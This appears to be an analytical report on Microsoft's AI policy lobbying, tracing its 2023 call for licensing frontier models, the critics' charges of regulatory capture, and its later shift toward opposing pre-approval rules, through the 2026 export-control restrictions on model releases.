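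In *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Cheng and Tanglis (2024) found that Microsoft had 60 lobbyists on AI-related issues in 2023. Only the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, with 81, and the software company Intuit, with 64, had more. Amazon had 35. Microsoft's first-quarter report names only 14 of its own lobbyists under the code that covers AI, so most of the 60 probably worked for outside firms. The count also includes lobbying on facial recognition and self-driving vehicles.

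Cheng and Tanglis also found that the number of AI lobbyists contacting the White House, across all clients, rose from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth. They link the growth in AI lobbying partly to the executive order, which is plausible given the timing. But filers give one list of agencies for a whole issue code, so some of those 931 may have talked to the White House about something else. Many more organisations also began to lobby on AI over the same period, and Cheng and Tanglis give no separate White House figure for Microsoft.

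### OpenAI's own lobbying

OpenAI reported no lobbying in the first nine months of 2023, according to OpenSecrets, although Altman asked senators for a licensing agency when he testified in May. The company registered to lobby late in the year, and Axios put its 2023 lobbying spending at $260,000. It presumably spent nearly all of that in the fourth quarter, when Microsoft spent about eight times as much. The issues OpenAI lobbied on included three AI bills, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy, copyright and journalism.

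Chan Park, who had left Microsoft to become OpenAI's top lobbyist, was no longer on Microsoft's list of lobbyists in the third quarter of 2024. The move gave OpenAI someone who knew Microsoft's Washington operation well. Both companies had publicly asked for licensing months before OpenAI registered to lobby, and Park's move is not evidence that they coordinated those requests.

In the summer of 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI joined Google and Anthropic in launching the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments on AI. The forum did not plan to lobby, according to a Reuters report cited by Axios. If it did not lobby, it would have had no lobbying reports to file.

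## How critics read the campaign, and what Microsoft has sought since

Some critics of Microsoft's 2023 proposal thought AI licences would protect big companies from competitors. Others thought a new agency would slow the whole industry down. Congressional staff told a reporter that technology companies were less supportive of binding rules in private than in public. By May 2025 Brad Smith was warning senators against requiring AI developers to get approval in advance, as a licence would.

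### Would licences keep competitors out?

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. Microsoft was easy to suspect of this because it owned data centres that licensed developers would probably rent, and it had invested in OpenAI, which could easily afford to apply for licences. A newcomer would have to pay for outside tests and wait for permission before selling anything. A developer that publishes its model's weights might not be able to get a licence at all.

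About two weeks after the Blueprint came out, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They were answering OpenAI and others and did not discuss Microsoft's plan, but much of what they wrote applies to it. They argued that malicious developers could ignore a licensing law, so a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. Microsoft had suggested such monitoring, but it works only while powerful models need a lot of computing power to train.

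The cost of training a model to a given standard was falling quickly. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper. Falcon, one of the best open language models in mid-2023, took 384 graphics chips and 60 days to train, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimated would cost less than $1 million. At the highest cloud price they cite, it would cost about $2.3 million, which a well-funded start-up could still afford. They concluded that licensing would hold back any given capability for a few years at most, after which too many developers could afford to build it for a government to police them all.

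In the meantime, only a handful of companies would build the leading models. A security flaw in one model could expose thousands of apps, and a job applicant rejected by one hiring model might be turned down by every employer that used it. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture". They also worried that licensed companies could dismiss their critics in later policy debates as outsiders who didn't understand AI.

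Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, was blunter about motives. In a June 2023 essay for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he used an old economists' story about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was harmful, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they could profit from illegal sales. Andreessen argued that in such movements the bootleggers usually win and end up with a cartel. He later said on a podcast that big companies wanted a barrier that only firms with "fleets of lawyers" could get over (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen had his own interest, since his firm invests in start-ups.

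Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, were more careful. They listed the Blueprint among several licensing proposals and warned that such schemes might keep others out "purposefully, or unintentionally". Their evidence comes from other licensed industries. Bringing a new drug to market, for instance, cost a median of $985 million, though that figure includes research a company would have to do anyway. They also acknowledged that standards can make companies behave more responsibly, and cited studies that found some health services improved after governments began licensing the people who provided them.

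Microsoft's best answer to the charge of regulatory capture was the narrow scope of its plan. Only a few frontier models would need licences, and any company that met the standards could run a licensed data centre. But Microsoft wanted to move from a compute threshold to one based on capabilities, which would widen the scope as training got cheaper and smaller developers reached the same capabilities. The government could keep raising the threshold to cover only frontier models, but it would then stop requiring licences for models it had recently considered dangerous. Any licensing scheme would face this problem, whatever its proponents' motives.

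People without Microsoft's interests also wanted licences. The law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* proposed in 2017 that an agency review the safety of algorithms before release, as Guha and colleagues recount. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed their licensing body in September 2023. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted to license only "dominant" platforms, those above set thresholds for monthly users and sales. Their bill would have burdened companies of Microsoft's size and spared newcomers, the opposite of what a capture theory predicts. Guha and colleagues objected that it would also have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

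Supporters of licensing the development of models, and not just their release, argue that someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its launch, so a rule that applied only at release could come too late. This argument does not depend on who benefits from the rule, although OpenAI's researchers were among those who made it. The independent support shows that people could want licences for honest reasons, but not that Microsoft did. How far the scheme would have protected Microsoft depends on the fees, tests and deadlines, which the company had left open.

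### What companies said in private

In *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, Henshall (2024) reported for *TIME* that AI companies were less supportive of regulation in private than in public. He interviewed two congressional staffers, two nonprofit advocates and two named experts. People who had attended private meetings with the companies, or knew about them, said the companies tended to ask for very permissive or voluntary rules (full text reposted by Espiritdescali). One staffer said that whenever Congress wants to make a technology company do something mandatory, "they're gonna push back on it."

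None of the people Henshall quoted accused Microsoft by name. He cited Smith's call for a licensing regime as an example of public support for regulation, then wrote in the next paragraph that "the same companies" were often less supportive in private. A reader could reasonably take that to include Microsoft, but it is weak evidence of what Microsoft's lobbyists said, especially about licences.

Divyansh Kaushik, a vice president at the Washington advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, was kinder to the companies. He told Henshall that most were trying to help lawmakers strengthen national security or the economy, though "the bottom line is important". This is mainly a defence of their motives. A company could believe that voluntary rules were best for the country and still ask for them in private after sounding more supportive of regulation in public.

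Microsoft could also have argued for light rules in private without contradicting the Blueprint, which proposed licences for only a few models. A lobbyist who opposed new duties for a hiring tool, for example, would have been following the published plan. To show duplicity, a critic would need evidence that Microsoft argued against licensing frontier models while Smith was publicly asking for it. Lobbying reports can't provide that evidence because they don't record positions.

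Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told Henshall that big technology companies probably spent five to ten times as much as civil society. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because bills to regulate AI were not moving. For a company that really wanted a licensing law, that was a failure. But Congress had many other reasons to do nothing, including the difficulty of the subject, so the outcome is little evidence of what Microsoft asked for.

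### Objections to a new agency

Opponents of regulation thought a government approval process would do more harm than the risks it was meant to control. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made this case at a hearing on 8 May 2025. His objection applies to Microsoft's proposal, although he was not attacking it. According to Tech Policy Press' transcript, he criticised the Biden administration's AI policies as "busybody bureaucracy" and argued that even guidance on best practice could choke innovation. He added that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such ideas.

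Cruz wanted Congress to regulate AI lightly, as it had deliberately done with the internet in the 1990s. As evidence, he said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and now differ by more than 50 percent. But he attributed the gap to shale oil and gas as well as technology, so the comparison can't show how much of it came from lighter regulation.

Guha and colleagues also advised against an AI "super-regulator", for more practical reasons. At least eight federal agencies already had some authority over AI. By October 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 500 medical devices that used AI. A new agency would have to compete with the others for scarce technical staff, and it would know less than they did about medicine, employment or finance.

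The agency would also have trouble designing a test. Regulators crash cars in ways that imitate real accidents, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what people will use it for. Developers update their models often, so the agency would have to decide which changes needed a new licence. A frontier model could also be out of date by the end of a review as long as the FDA's, which took a median of 10.1 months for a standard drug application in 2018. Guha and colleagues preferred that regulators start by requiring companies to report harmful incidents and by supervising independent auditors.

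The objection that a new agency would duplicate the work of existing regulators is weaker against Microsoft's plan than against an agency for all AI, because Microsoft wanted those regulators to keep responsibility for applications. The difficulty of testing models is a stronger objection, since Microsoft never explained what a model would have to do to pass.

By the 2025 hearing, prior approval had little support on the committee. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone, even on his side, was proposing European-style approval before release, although most people accepted the need for some guardrails. Less than two years earlier, Smith had praised a bipartisan plan to license AI.

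### Microsoft's lobbying in late 2024

Microsoft's in-house lobbying report for July to September 2024, which the U.S. Senate publishes, covers several AI bills but no proposal to license AI. It lists the CREATE AI Act, the National AI Commission Act and the AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act. The last of these would have companies with the highest-risk systems certify their own compliance. The report no longer lists the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Microsoft had listed in early 2023. The word "licensing" appears only in a line about competition, trade and procurement carried over from earlier reports.

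One entry, "Authorization and Funding for the US AI Safety Institute", comes closer to the Blueprint. Microsoft did not say that it supported the institute, though its wording suggests so. The institute was a small body within NIST that tested advanced models by agreement with their developers. Authorisation by Congress would have made it harder for a later president to close. The institute could have built up much of the expertise that a licensing agency needs, but it had no power to stop a release.

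Microsoft named individual bills, and even the funding of a single institute, but no licensing proposal. This is some evidence that licences were not a priority that quarter, though Microsoft may have discussed them under its general AI entry, which could cover almost anything. The omission is not evidence that Microsoft opposed licences, and Congress may have had no licensing plan with a realistic chance of passing.

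### A joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz

On 1 November 2024, less than two weeks after filing that report, Microsoft published a policy statement with the firm of Marc Andreessen, one of licensing's loudest critics. *AI for startups* (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024) set out what they wanted from the government. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, signed it with Smith, Andreessen and Andreessen's partner, Ben Horowitz.

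They asked for rules that focus on how people apply and misuse AI, and only where the benefits outweigh the costs, including unnecessary bureaucracy for start-ups. The four also wanted the government to protect open-source models, which they said gave start-ups more choice and might be safer because more people could check them for flaws. They wanted developers to be free to decide how to distribute their models.

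This is hard to reconcile with the Blueprint. Microsoft had wanted to require licences for the most powerful models based on their capabilities, before anyone had misused them. It had also wanted those models to run only in licensed data centres, which would rule out letting anyone download them. The two positions are compatible only if the freedom to distribute models excludes the most powerful ones, and the statement contains no such exception.

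The signatories acknowledged that their companies "might not agree on everything", and a joint statement would naturally leave out a policy that one side strongly opposed. Omitting licences therefore did not amount to withdrawing the proposal. But Microsoft also signed general principles that an opponent could quote against its licensing plan.

### What Smith asked for in 2025

Smith testified at the May 2025 hearing alongside Sam Altman and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Federal AI policy had changed since 2023. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, and the hearing was about how to beat China in AI. According to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025), the four companies pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support.

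In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, Smith (2025) did not ask for AI licences or an AI agency. Microsoft had divided the technology into three layers in 2023 to explain where new regulation should go. Smith used the same layers to explain what help the industry needed, including half a million more electricians over the next decade, more money for basic research and better access to government data.

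Smith wanted a "lead agency" to speed up federal permits for electricity and other infrastructure. He told the committee that a federal wetlands permit could take 18 to 24 months, compared with six to nine for state and local permits. By his count, Microsoft had recently had 872 permit applications open in more than 40 countries.

In 2023 Microsoft wanted licensed data centres in the United States to meet security standards, and it later supported such standards for a different purpose. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips. Smith opposed its caps on how many chips countries such as Poland and Switzerland could buy, but supported its security standards for the data centres that received them. Those standards were meant to stop chips and AI services from reaching China.

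Smith departed most clearly from the Blueprint when Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. Altman said it would be disastrous. Smith agreed and, according to Tech Policy Press, added that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements" because they would slow innovation. The deployment licence he had asked for in 2023 is a pre-approval requirement. His answer didn't distinguish a narrow licence for a few models from the broad, European-style system Cruz described.

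Smith still supported some government involvement. Asked whether the country needed NIST to set AI standards, he said yes, while Altman said it could help but wasn't necessary. Smith also continued to back labels on AI-made images, video and audio, another idea from the Blueprint. In both cases he described standards that the industry would largely develop itself.

By May 2025, Microsoft had left its request out of two major policy statements, and Smith had spoken against the kind of rule it would have created. That is a change of position in practice, though no formal withdrawal is confirmed. A critic could say that Microsoft had stopped pretending in public and begun to ask openly for what Henshall's sources said companies had wanted all along. Microsoft could also have judged that licensing had no chance under Trump and that asking for it would lose goodwill the company needed on exports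 and electricity. But the joint statement came out four days before the 2024 election, so Trump's victory can't explain the whole change.

Lobbying on other AI issues kept growing. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) found that the White House's wish for frontier companies to succeed had largely displaced talk of regulating them. Quartz, citing figures from the nonpartisan group Issue One, reported that technology companies including Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025. Congress twice failed to pass a ban on state AI rules that year. Senator Hawley, who co-wrote the licensing framework that Smith praised, accused the companies of repeating what they had done with social media.

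These totals cover much more than regulation. A lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that many organisations were in Washington to gain an advantage in the market or win government contracts. Microsoft listed AI at the Defense Department as a separate lobbying issue in 2024.

### The 2026 controls on model releases

In June 2026 the federal government began to restrict some model releases without a licensing law. An executive order that month asked developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, a legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing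 system.

The government had gained some of the power Microsoft wanted it to have in 2023, but not in the way Microsoft had proposed. Under the Blueprint, a new regulator would have set safety requirements and licensed the models that met them. In 2026 an existing department instead used powers designed for controlling exports, and it was much harder for developers to know in advance what would get a model blocked. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft supported or opposed these controls, or whether it has since returned to its own proposal.
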